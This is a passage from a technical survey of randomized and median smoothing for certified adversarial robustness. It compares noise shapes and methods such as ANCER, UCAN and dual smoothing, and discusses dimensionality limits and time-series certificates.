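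The table gives the upper percentile for three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation. Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between two limits. Laplace noise has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and produces extreme values more often.

| ℓ1 size of the attack, in standard deviations | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 75.3 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
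| 1.5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| 2 | None | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| 3 | None | 99.87 | 99.3 |

Uniform noise gives the tightest percentiles for small attacks but no bound beyond 1.73 standard deviations. Once an attack shifts the noise that far along one input, at least half the noisy copies can fall outside the original noise's range, where the original outputs provide no information. The width of the certificate also depends on how widely the model's outputs spread under each kind of noise, which the table does not show.

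The change of units applies to these noises as well. If uniform noise runs from −λᵢ to λᵢ in input i, the median stays within the percentiles

0.5 − s/2 and 0.5 + s/2, where s = |δ₁|/λ₁ + |δ₂|/λ₂ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d.

With limits of 0.1 and 1, for instance, a perturbation of (0.02, 0.2) gives s = 0.4, so the bounds are the 30th and 70th percentiles. The certified region is a stretched diamond instead of an ellipsoid. Eiras and colleagues proved the classifier version of this result.

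### Which shape suits which norm

Yang and colleagues use geometry to explain why uniform noise does well against small ℓ1 attacks. Suppose the noise is uniform over a shape of area 1. An attack shifts the shape, and it can most change the outputs in the part of the shifted shape outside the original. For a short shift, the area of that part is roughly the length of the shift multiplied by the shape's width at right angles to the shift. The best shape keeps this product small for the worst perturbation the attacker can choose.

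With two inputs, we can compare a square, a disc and a diamond (the square turned by 45 degrees). The square is 1 wide when it moves parallel to a side and 1.41 when it moves along a diagonal. The disc is 1.13 wide in every direction. The table gives the worst product for a perturbation of size 1 in each norm.

| Shape of the noise | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
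| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Multiplying an entry by the size of a small attack gives how far the percentiles must move from 50. For an ℓ1 attack of size 0.1, the square requires the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the diamond about the 36th and 64th. The square is best for ℓ1 because the worst ℓ1 attacks change a single input, which moves the square parallel to a side, the direction in which it is narrowest. The diamond is narrowest in the direction of the worst ℓ∞ attacks, which change both inputs equally.

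The best shapes are Wulff crystals, which the physicist George Wulff proposed in 1901 as the shapes that minimise a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. With more inputs, the Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a twelve-sided solid with three inputs, but with thousands it is far more complicated and hard to draw noise from. However, a ball gets closer to the optimum for ℓ∞ as the number of inputs grows, so Gaussian noise, which has equal density at all points the same distance from the input, remains a reasonable choice.

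A theorem by Yang and colleagues extends this from uniform noise to other distributions. Among distributions whose high-density regions have the same volumes, those with regions shaped like the Wulff crystal minimise how fast a probability of one half can change. This applies to classifiers only at inputs that the model barely gets right, but it applies to median smoothing at every input when the attack is small, because the relevant percentiles are then close to 50. The theorem does not cover larger attacks, which involve percentiles further from 50.

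Their experiments with classifiers mostly agree with the theory. The table shows the share of test images that each smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified at a given ℓ1 radius, using 100,000 noisy copies per image.

| Data and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 42% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 16% | 3% |
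| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 43% | 18% |

Uniform noise kept its lead at large radii, although the earlier comparison at a fixed standard deviation might suggest it would fail there. Yang and colleagues trained models at many noise levels and reported the best result at each radius, so wider noise could cover the larger attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks, other noises with spherical symmetry performed about as well as Gaussian noise but no better. Against ℓ∞ attacks, these spherical noises did better than noises shaped like cubes or diamonds.

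Even the best noise gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks on images. In the rectangle example, the ellipse had to be √2 times as large to reach the corners. With d inputs the factor is √d, or about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and r = 1.44 then covers a change of only 0.0009 to every brightness value, about a quarter of one step out of 255. Yang and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, no other noise can improve on this by more than a constant factor if the smoothing is to stay useful and the certificate uses only the label probabilities.

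For a fixed spread in each pixel, the certified radius can shrink as d grows even when its formula does not contain d. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), Hong and colleagues list a certified ℓ∞ radius of λ ln(1/(2(1 − P))). The largest coordinate of this noise averages dλ, so keeping the spread in each pixel at 0.25 requires a λ of about 0.000003. At P = 0.925, the radius is then about 0.000005, far smaller than the one for Gaussian noise.

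## Choosing the noise shape for a model or an input

A designer who knows the attacker's limits can shape the noise to match them. Otherwise the designer has to search for a shape, once for the whole model or separately for each input. Searching separately for each input gives larger certificates, but it lets an attacker influence the noise, so the usual proof no longer applies.

### Volume, ball or the attacker's own region

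The search needs a measure of the certified ellipsoid's size, such as the proxy radius, which reflects its volume, or the radius of the largest ball inside it. The search can increase the volume without enlarging the ball, because the ball's radius depends only on the shortest semi-axis.

The next table gives both measures for the detector whose certified ellipse was 0.250 by 1.66. The last column gives the largest multiple of an attacker's limits that the certificate covers, when those limits form an ellipse of 0.1 by 1.

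| Certified region | Proxy radius | Largest ball | Multiple of the attacker's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| Ellipse, 0.250 by 1.66 | 0.64 | 0.250 | 1.66 |
| Ellipse, 1.66 by 0.250 | 0.64 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The two ellipses have the same volume, and the largest ball that fits inside each is the same size, but only one ellipse covers this attacker. The ball is the right measure if the attacker can move the input by a fixed distance in any direction, and the last column is the right measure if the attacker has known, uneven limits. Volume measures how much of the space around an input gives the same prediction, but an attacker looks for the weakest direction.

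### ANCER

Eiras and colleagues designed ANCER to maximise the volume for each image without shrinking the ball. If R is the certified radius under the best isotropic noise for that image, the goal is to

maximise r · (σ₁σ₂ … σ_d)^(1/d), subject to r · min(σ₁, …, σ_d) ≥ R.

The difficulty is that r depends on the spreads, because more noise usually makes the top label less likely. ANCER solves an easier version of the problem:

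1. Find the best isotropic noise level for the image, using an earlier method by Alfarra and others.
2. Give every brightness value that spread, then adjust the spreads individually over 100 steps. Each step uses 100 noisy copies and rewards both a larger volume and a larger ball.
3. After each step, reset any spread that has fallen below its starting value.
4. Freeze the spreads and certify the image with 100,000 noisy copies.

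The table shows the average certified radius in several experiments, with misclassified images counting as zero. The ℓ2 experiments used networks trained on noisy images with the method of Cohen and colleagues, and the ℓ1 experiments used uniform noise.

| Data and norm | One σ for all images | Best σ for each image | ANCER, ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
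| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

In the last row, ANCER doubled the proxy radius compared with the best isotropic noise for each image, but left the ℓ1 ball almost unchanged. The change would therefore make almost no difference to an attacker limited only by ℓ1 size.

Uneven noise can enlarge a ball only if it makes the outputs more concentrated. In the ℓ2 rows, where the balls are larger, the extra noise may have done this by hiding pixels that supported competing labels. The further 100 steps may also have found a better overall noise level than the isotropic search did. But the easier version of the problem does not guarantee a larger ball. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with another method, MACER, the share of images classified correctly and certified at radius 1 fell from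 40% to 34%.

The search adds a moderate amount of computation. Certifying an ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor took 147 seconds with the search and 109.5 seconds with a fixed σ.

### RANCER and UCAN

RANCER, the method of Rumezhak et al., extends ANCER to rotated ellipsoids by using a full covariance matrix.

Hong and colleagues replace the search with a generator that supplies the noise directly. Their framework, UCAN, has three versions:

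- A fixed pattern sets the noise at position (a, b), measured from the centre of the image, to κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι. The constant ι sets the noise at the centre, and κ sets how quickly it grows towards the borders.
- A dataset-wide generator learns one spread and one offset for each pixel while the classifier trains. The offset is a constant that the method adds to every noisy copy. Training rewards correct labels under noise, and also rewards either a larger average spread, which increases the volume, or a larger minimum spread, which increases the ball.
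- An input-specific generator uses two small networks. One computes a map of offsets from the image, and the other computes a map of spreads from the image plus its offsets.

Generating the noise takes almost no time compared with running the classifier on 100,000 copies of the input. On ImageNet, the input-specific version took 27.43 seconds per image on four graphics processors, and ordinary smoothing took 27.09.

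The fixed pattern barely changed the certified ball, and made it worse on CIFAR-10. The dataset-wide generator improved the ball modestly and the volume much more. Only the input-specific generator greatly improved the ball. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method labelled correctly and certified at a given ℓ2 radius.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
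| Cohen and colleagues, fixed σ | 61% | 43% | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| RANCER | 81% | 48% | 11% | – | – |
| ANCER | 85% | 77% | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| UCAN, input-specific | 83% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 68% |

The ANCER row comes from Eiras and colleagues, and the other rows come from Hong and colleagues, whose own comparison uses ANCER's weaker results on the MACER-trained network. ANCER's results also come from a smaller classifier than UCAN's. RANCER's figures are hard to interpret because measuring with a ball ignores the long axes of a rotated ellipsoid.

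UCAN's headline gain of 182.6% is at radius 2.25, where it certified 65% of images, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At radius 2, its certified accuracy was lower when measured by the proxy radius than by the ball on CIFAR-10 (61% against 68%), but higher on ImageNet (54% against 50%). For a single model, the proxy radius can never be smaller than the ball's radius, so the CIFAR-10 figures must come from separately trained versions.

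Hong and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a tighter proof. But for Gaussian noise, their change of units gives the same ellipsoid formula as ANCER, so the gain must come from the choice of noise and the training of the classifier. The choice of noise also creates a problem for the guarantee.

### How an attacker can change the noise

The median theorem requires the same noise before and after an attack. If a program selects the noise from the input it receives, a perturbation can change the spread, and even a very small change can break the certificate. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 nearly always has a length within 0.5 of 97. Suppose a detector returns 320 for every image closer than 97.5 to x and 600 for every image further away. More than 99% of the noisy copies of x then give 320, so with a fixed σ the median is certified to stay at 320 for ε = 0.36.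 If the attacked image makes the selector raise σ by 1%, to 0.2525, the typical length of the noise is about 98, more than 99% of the copies give 600, and the median becomes 600.

The theorem is stated for every base model, so this one is a counterexample even though no real detector behaves like it. The certificate for a selected noise level therefore needs an additional argument.

### Storing certified regions

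ANCER deals with the problem by remembering its earlier answers. After certifying an image, it stores the image, its label and its certified region. It then compares each new image with every stored region that has a different label:

- If the new image lies inside a stored region, the system abstains.
- If the two regions overlap but the new image lies outside the stored one, the system shrinks the new region to a ball that avoids the overlap.
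- If they do not overlap, the new region stays as it is.

Checking whether two ellipsoids overlap is slow in thousands of dimensions, so ANCER first draws a ball around each one and checks whether the balls overlap. It runs the full ellipsoid check only if they do.

Once a region is in memory, no later input inside it can receive a different label, though an attacker can still force an abstention. The protection also depends on the order in which inputs arrive. A camera may see only the attacked image, and the system then stores the wrong label with a region around that image. If the original image arrives later and lies inside that region, the system will abstain on it or repeat the wrong label.

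Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters, but report that overlaps were so rare that the effect was almost negligible. Their test images were different photographs, which are usually far apart. An attacked image is designed to be very close to its original, so overlaps should be much more common under attack.

Memory also slows prediction. An ordinary smoothed classifier can return a label from relatively few noisy copies of the input without computing a certificate, but a classifier with memory needs a certified region for every prediction. Each comparison also takes longer as the number of stored regions grows. Eiras and colleagues suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated, and consider ANCER suitable for offline work where speed is not critical.

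### Freezing the noise at the clean input

Hong and colleagues deny that memory is needed. Their proof assumes that the generator computes the noise from the clean input x and that the smoothed classifier uses the same noise for every perturbed version x + δ. Under that assumption the certificate is correct, because the noise does not depend on δ.

A deployed system cannot meet the assumption because it receives x + δ and has no access to x. UCAN's published prediction algorithm runs the generator on the input it receives, so an attacked image gets its own offsets and spreads. The certificate applies to a classifier that uses the offsets and spreads computed from the clean image, and gives no guarantee for the one that makes the predictions.

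The offsets make this gap especially serious. In the experiments, each offset could lie between −1 and 1, so two opposite patterns of offsets on a CIFAR-10 image can be about 111 apart. Noise with a spread of 1 has a standard deviation of only 1 along the line between them. A generator could therefore predict the label from the clean image and encode its prediction in the offsets, and the classifier could recover it from practically every noisy copy. The certified radius would reach 3.81, the maximum for 100,000 copies, even if a tiny perturbation of the image could change the prediction.

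There is no evidence that UCAN's generator does this, but Hong and colleagues observe that it produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and that objects remain recognisable at spreads near 1. The offsets thus let through information that the noise is supposed to hide. The large gains in the table should not count as evidence of robustness until someone attacks the generator and the classifier together or certifies the generator.

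The fixed pattern and the dataset-wide generator do not have this problem because they give every input the same noise. Their offsets are also harmless, since a constant offset is part of the base model.

### Limiting how fast the noise can vary

Another approach lets σ depend on the input but restricts how quickly it can change. Súkeník and colleagues proved certificates for this approach in 2022. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Sun, Mao and Vechev report that this proof allows σ to vary very little.

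Gaussian noise added to d inputs has a length of about σ√d, and that length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, regardless of d. As d grows, smaller relative changes in σ are therefore enough to produce noise of clearly different lengths. A proof that covers every base model has to allow for one that reacts to length, like the detector that switched from 320 to 600. On large images, σ must therefore stay almost constant throughout the region an attacker can reach.

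The results on CIFAR-10 reflect this restriction. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues' method certified 62% of images at radius 0.25 and 18% at radius 1, while a fixed σ certified 61% and 22%.

### Certifying that the noise level stays the same

Sun and colleagues avoid the restriction by choosing from a short list of noise levels and proving that the choice cannot change near the input. Their selector is itself a smoothed classifier whose labels are values of σ:

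1. Add noise with a fixed spread σₑ to copies of the input, and let the selector vote on a level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
2. Compute the radius R_σ within which the winning level cannot change, using the ordinary formula for classifiers.
3. Smooth the main classifier with the chosen level and compute its certified radius R_c.
4. Report the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Within the reported radius, the noise level is constant, so the main classifier behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ. Outside it, σ can change abruptly. For example, if σₑ = 1 and the selector chooses 0.5 on 80% of the copies, R_σ is 0.84. If the main classifier then returns its top label on 95% of copies, R_c is 0.82, and the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.82. The two calculations split the permitted failure probability, and the method needs no memory.

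Training the selector requires certifying each training image at every level to find which gives the largest radius. Sun and colleagues saved time by using only 100 noisy copies for this. Choosing the wrong level matters less when two levels give nearly the same radius, so they trained the selector on a score for each level instead of a single right answer. They also trained it to give consistent answers under noise, which increases R_σ. Training took about 19.5 hours of processor time for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, labelling the training images alone took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

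The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method labelled correctly and certified, using 10,000 noisy copies. Multiscale, the method from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, picks the largest noise level that can certify the input.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
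| 1.0 | 0 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains for dual smoothing over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every radius tested up to 1.25, even though dual smoothing's classifier had extra training. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, and at radius 2 a fixed σ of 1 certified 24% of images, compared with 17% for dual smoothing.

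Dual smoothing gives one system some protection at both small and large radii. Certification takes 60% longer, however, and a user who knows the size of the attack can usually do as well or better by choosing one suitable σ.

Giving the selector more noise levels to choose from did not help. Without the extra training of the classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 48% with levels 0.25 and 0.5 to 41% after adding 1, and to 35% after also adding 0.75. Sun and colleagues suggest that with more levels, the best one is harder to predict and the selector's own certified radius may become too small. The same problems would probably arise for a selector choosing among many noise shapes.

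### Median smoothing for the noise level

If the selector predicts σ as a continuous number, it is a regression model, and median smoothing can protect it. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the selector, a neural network, to balance correct labels, which favour weak noise, against closeness to a target noise level, which prevents σ from shrinking towards zero. The user can change the balance after training.

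To certify an image against perturbations of length up to D, the method runs the selector on noisy copies of the image and sets σ to the median of the predicted noise levels. The percentile theorem gives a lower and an upper limit for the σ that an attacked image could receive. If the limits are 0.2 and 0.3, the classifier must return the same label at every σ in that range. The certified radius is the smaller of D and the smallest radius over the range, since the limits do not hold for perturbations longer than D.

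Hase and colleagues certified the classifier only at the two limits of the σ range and at the median, and treated the result as approximate. The radius could be smaller at some value in between, so the published curves are not strict guarantees. Rounding σ to a short list of values would fix this, because the method could then certify the classifier at every value in the range.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, the selector improved certified accuracy over a fixed σ only if the attacker did not attack the selector. When the certificate allowed for such attacks, certified accuracy was close to that of a fixed σ for small perturbations and lower for larger ones. Clipping σ to a narrow range (0.16 to 0.24 for a classifier trained with σ = 0.25, for example) reduced this drop in accuracy, but it also removes much of the freedom that the selector was meant to provide.

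In experiments where the attacker had full knowledge of the system, attacking the selector without median smoothing caused a large drop in accuracy. Median smoothing reduced the drop, especially for larger perturbations, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The complete system still balanced clean and attacked accuracy better than a fixed σ did. These experiments support median smoothing as a practical defence for the selector more strongly than the certificates do.

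### Choosing noise for a regression model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The only regression model is Hase and colleagues' selector, which predicts a noise level for a classifier and itself uses isotropic noise. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much uneven noise would narrow the certificate for a bounding box or a quality score.

The safest design to carry over from classification is noise learned once and fixed for all inputs, because the median theorem for a covariance matrix Σ already covers it. But the search would need a different goal, since a regression model has no top label. A designer could set a tolerance for the output, such as 300 to 340 for an edge, and search for the noise that keeps the output within it over the largest region of inputs. If the attacker's limits are known, the designer can instead fix the noise shape and search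 only for its scale.

Choosing a noise shape is harder when a model has several outputs. The pixels that determine the left edge of a box are usually not the ones that determine the right edge, so noise that suits one edge may blur the other. Using different noise for each edge would solve this, but a detector would then have to process four sets of noisy copies, one for each edge.

Dual smoothing also extends to regression. A selector could choose between a few noise shapes, and the median certificate would hold wherever the choice provably stays the same. But if the selector uses isotropic noise, its certified region is a ball. A ball of radius 0.5 would cut the ellipse of 0.250 by 1.66 to 0.5 in its long direction and remove most of the benefit. The selector would need large noise in every direction in which any of the shapes is long, and it would still have to choose reliably under that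 noise.

Median smoothing of the selector works best when the selector chooses a single noise level, σ, for the whole input. The certificate for the output would have to cover the median's range at every σ the attacker could make the selector choose. If those ranges were 305 to 335 at σ = 0.2 and 303 to 332 at σ = 0.25, the combined certificate would run from 303 to 335. If the selector chose a separate σ for each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image, there would be far too many combinations to check.

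## Where smoothing defences fall short

Better noise cannot remove every weakness of smoothing. Sampling and rounding errors can make a certificate false, and other problems would remain even with exact arithmetic and unlimited noisy copies. For images, the most severe of these is vulnerability to attacks that slightly change every brightness value.

### Why small changes to every value add up

Suppose an attacker can change every value in an image by up to 8/255, a common limit in tests of classifiers. If the image has d values, the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach √d × 8/255. The table compares this length with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. The last column gives the number of noisy copies needed for a finite upper bound at 99.999% confidence.

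| Input | Values | ℓ2 length | Multiple of σ | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements | 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 28 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 3.5 | about 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.74 | 7.0 | about 6.5 trillion |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 48.7 | about 10^518 |

For the largest image, the two percentiles that bound the median leave out about one output in 10^517 at each end. No sample could be large enough to estimate them, and the range between them would include practically everything the base model can return. With 2,000 noisy copies, ε/σ cannot exceed about 2.53, so σ would have to be at least 4.8. That much noise is unrealistic, since it is nearly five times the full range from black to white.

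The average brightness of the image shows why the noise does so little to hide an attack. Independent noise in different values mostly cancels out, so σ = 0.25 typically moves the average by only 0.25/388, or about 0.0006. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 raises the average by 0.031, which is 49 times as much. Suppose a base model returns 320 when the average is less than 0.01 above its value in the clean image, and 600 otherwise. It will return 320 for practically all noisy copies of the clean image and 600 for practically all noisy copies of the attacked one. The certificate has to allow for such a model, even if it is unrealistic.

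Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use the sum of the inputs in a similar way to show that other kinds of noise do little better. Their main theorem covers noise that is independent between inputs and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution in each. For a median with 92.5% of outputs at or below some limit, the argument is:

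1. The sum of the noise over d inputs has standard deviation σ√d, whatever the distribution in each input.
2. Choose a threshold s that this sum stays below 92.5% of the time. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, implies that s is at most 2.58σ√d.
3. Let the base model return 320 below the threshold and 600 above it. On the clean input, 92.5% of the outputs are 320.
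4. An attacker who raises every input by s/d moves the centre of the noise onto the threshold. Any larger change makes the median 600.

The change to each input in step 4 is at most 2.58σ/√d. For the large image, this limit is 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. Gaussian noise with the same spread certifies 0.0009 at these percentiles, so no other noise of this kind could certify twice as much.

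Uniform noise does much worse, although it was the best choice against small ℓ1 attacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that its certified ℓ∞ radius is always below 2√3σ/d, so the bound shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. Suppose a base model returns 320 if every value is within the noise's range of the clean image, and 600 if even one value is outside it. With 150,528 values, shifting each by about 0.000004, a thousandth of a brightness step, is enough to make the model return 600 for half the noisy copies.

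### Whether anisotropic noise escapes the limit

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is the same in every input and calculate how large any noise must be for a smoothing guarantee to hold for every base model.

The proof relies on the many perpendicular directions available to an ℓ∞ attacker. With four inputs, the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are all perpendicular. Each changes every input by 1 but has an ℓ2 length of 2. With d inputs, there are at least d/2 such patterns, each changing at least half the inputs. The noise must be wide along all of them, and variances in perpendicular directions add up, so the average variance per input must grow in proportion to d.

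If a designer wants the 40th and 60th percentiles to bound the median for the large image under changes of up to 8/255, the theorem requires an average variance of at least 3.7, or a standard deviation of about 1.9. Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 48.

This limit also applies to anisotropic noise. If a designer concentrates the noise in a few pixels, the attacker can change the others, to which the same theorem applies. Blum and colleagues use this argument to show that the noise variance must grow with d in at least 99% of the pixels. Correlated noise does not help, because the theorem covers every distribution.

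Anisotropic noise can still help if the attacker cannot change every input. If the attacker can change only 1,000 known values, the longest perturbation at 8/255 is 0.99 instead of 12.2. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to those values would then be enough to get a finite bound from 2,000 copies.

Large noise does not always ruin a prediction. A model that uses only an image's average brightness would still work at σ = 8, because the noise would typically move the average by only 0.02. Yang and colleagues therefore regard the result of Blum and colleagues as indirect evidence against smoothing. The limit that Yang and colleagues prove for ℓ∞ certificates that use only label probabilities applies directly to certified accuracy. It also covers noise that varies with the input, so using a noise selector does not remove the limit.

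### How far the classifier results apply to medians

These theorems concern classifiers, but they also limit the guarantees that median smoothing can provide. When the base model has only two possible outputs, median smoothing is majority voting. A method that gave every base model a narrow median certificate against large ℓ∞ attacks would therefore also certify classifiers in cases where the theorems rule this out.

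The percentile certificate uses only the shares of outputs below certain thresholds, which correspond to label probabilities. A certificate for the mean that also uses the gradient relies on more information, so the limit that Yang and colleagues prove does not cover it. This exception hardly matters in practice, because the gradient bound contains the factor e^(R²/σ²), which exceeds 10^1000 when the perturbation size R is 49 times σ.

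The theorems do not show that a real network's median moves this far. Successful attacks often need perturbations several times larger than the certified radius. But to prove that a particular network is safe against an ℓ∞ attack on a large image, a designer would need a method that examines the network itself instead of treating it as a black box.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, one bound does not show that the problem extends to ℓ2 attacks, although it seems to. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound, a result by Wu and colleagues for symmetric noise. If the top label has probability P and the input has d dimensions, the certified ℓ2 radius is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains slightly more than a share P of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d. The two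 factors of √d cancel, so the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size.

### Features that the median removes

Smoothing can also remove a correct feature of the base model. Suppose a model predicts how strongly a machine vibrates at a given speed. It correctly returns 10 within 0.1 of a resonant speed and 1 everywhere else. At the resonant speed, the median is 10 only if more than half the noisy speeds stay within 0.1, which requires σ below 0.148. With more noise, the median is 1 at every speed.

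The table uses exact probabilities for an input at the resonant speed.

| σ | Noisy copies in the peak | Median | Mean | Certified radius of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.4% | 10 | 9.6 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 10 | 7.1 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 31.1% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 1 | 2.4 | 0.500 |

Mean smoothing underestimates the peak but keeps some trace of it. Median smoothing preserves the peak's full height until σ reaches 0.148, then removes the peak entirely. Beyond that point, adding noise increases the certified radius around the wrong answer. The radius at σ = 0.5 is almost six times the radius at σ = 0.05.

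Median smoothing handles a real peak the same way as a false one, such as the small region where a detector wrongly returned 600, because the median depends only on how many noisy copies of the input land in a region.

No choice of σ can both preserve the peak and certify a radius of 0.2, because an attacker who changes the speed by 0.2 moves it off the peak, where the correct answer is 1. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly the true output can change before choosing σ.

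Median smoothing more easily removes features that depend on many inputs. If the base model returns a special value only inside a ball around x, that ball must contain more than half the noisy copies to affect the median. Its radius must be at least 0.67σ with one input, 3.1σ with ten, and about 388σ with the 150,528 values of the large image. A feature that depends on a single combination of pixels, such as their average, is easier to preserve because it has to extend only 0.67σ on each side of x.

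### Stable predictions that are wrong

A designer who compared only certified radii would choose σ = 0.5 for the vibration model and lose the peak. A model with a constant output could score even better. For example, an age model that returns 40 for every photograph has a certificate of 40 to 40 against any perturbation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same label everywhere with a probability of 0.75, and so gets a certificate for every input but has low accuracy.

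*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) applied median smoothing to models that give each section of a time series an anomaly score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. On credit-card data, the smoothed COUTA detector had a certificate for 99.86% of inputs. But smoothing reduced its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.192 to 0.003. The chance that it ranked a random anomaly above a random normal input fell from 90% to 30%, which is worse than guessing.

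When Liu and colleagues raised σ from 1 to 2 on another dataset, SMD, COUTA's average certified radius rose from 0.121 to 0.456 and the share of inputs with a certificate rose from 83% to 95%, but its F1 score fell from 0.673 to 0.315.

A certificate also cannot show whether an attack has already happened. Suppose the smoothed model estimates a 60-year-old woman's age as 58 from her original photograph. An attacker then adds a perturbation of length 2, far beyond the assumed limit of 0.36, and the estimate drops to 34. If the noisy outputs for the altered photograph are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the new certificate for σ = 0.25 runs from 32.6 to 35.4. This certificate is valid, but it looks just like one for an unaltered photograph of a 34-year-old woman.

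Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified regions, because they often lie close to a boundary between labels. They regard this as an unproven rule of thumb, and they think the only reliable warning from certification is a missing certificate.

### Attacks that ℓ2 length describes badly

Many realistic changes to an image have a far greater ℓ2 length than the perturbations a certificate covers. The table gives this length for three changes to a 224 by 224 colour image, again compared with σ = 0.25.

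| Change | ℓ2 length | Multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker over 20 by 20 pixels, changing each value by 0.5 | 17.3 | 69 |
| Shift by one pixel, if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05 | 19.4 | 78 |
| Haze that brightens every value by 0.1 | 38.8 | 155 |

The detector certificates for ε = 0.36 do not cover a sticker on less than 1% of the picture, a shift that a person might not notice, or a small rotation. The rotation has an effect similar to the shift, but it moves pixels near the edges further than those near the centre.

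Cullen and colleagues say that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover some attacks, including rotations and shifts. They also show that an ℓ2 certificate covers ℓ1 attacks only up to the same size. Larger ℓ1 attacks can fall outside the certified region, although not all of them will change the prediction. In their work on regression, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues acknowledge that the threat model may not match what an attacker does.

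If a change to an image has only a few parameters, a designer can add noise to those parameters instead of the pixels. For rotations, the base model would rotate the image by a given angle before making a prediction, and the percentile theorem would bound the median prediction over a range of angles. The theorem does not apply exactly, because rotating an image twice on a pixel grid gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by the total angle. The method is harder to apply to weather, which is difficult to describe with a few parameters.

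### A certificate for time-warped series

Time shifts cause a similar problem. If a pulse arrives one step late, the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The ℓ2 distance between them is 1.41, although they have the same shape. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such delays. It pairs the moments of the two series in order, can match one moment with several, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. The DTW distance here is zero.

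Liu and colleagues convert a median certificate into one for DTW. They first find an ℓ2 radius r within which the alarm decision cannot change, using the percentile theorem. They then proceed as follows:

1. Draw an envelope around the series. At each moment, its upper and lower edges are the highest and lowest values of the series within w steps.
2. Let Δᵢ be the largest distance from the series to its envelope at moment i, and let R = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …). A series inside the envelope can be up to R away from the original in ℓ2 distance, even if its DTW distance is very small.
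3. If r is no larger than R, report a radius of zero. If r is larger, any series more than r away must leave the envelope, and the distance by which it does so gives a lower limit on its DTW distance.

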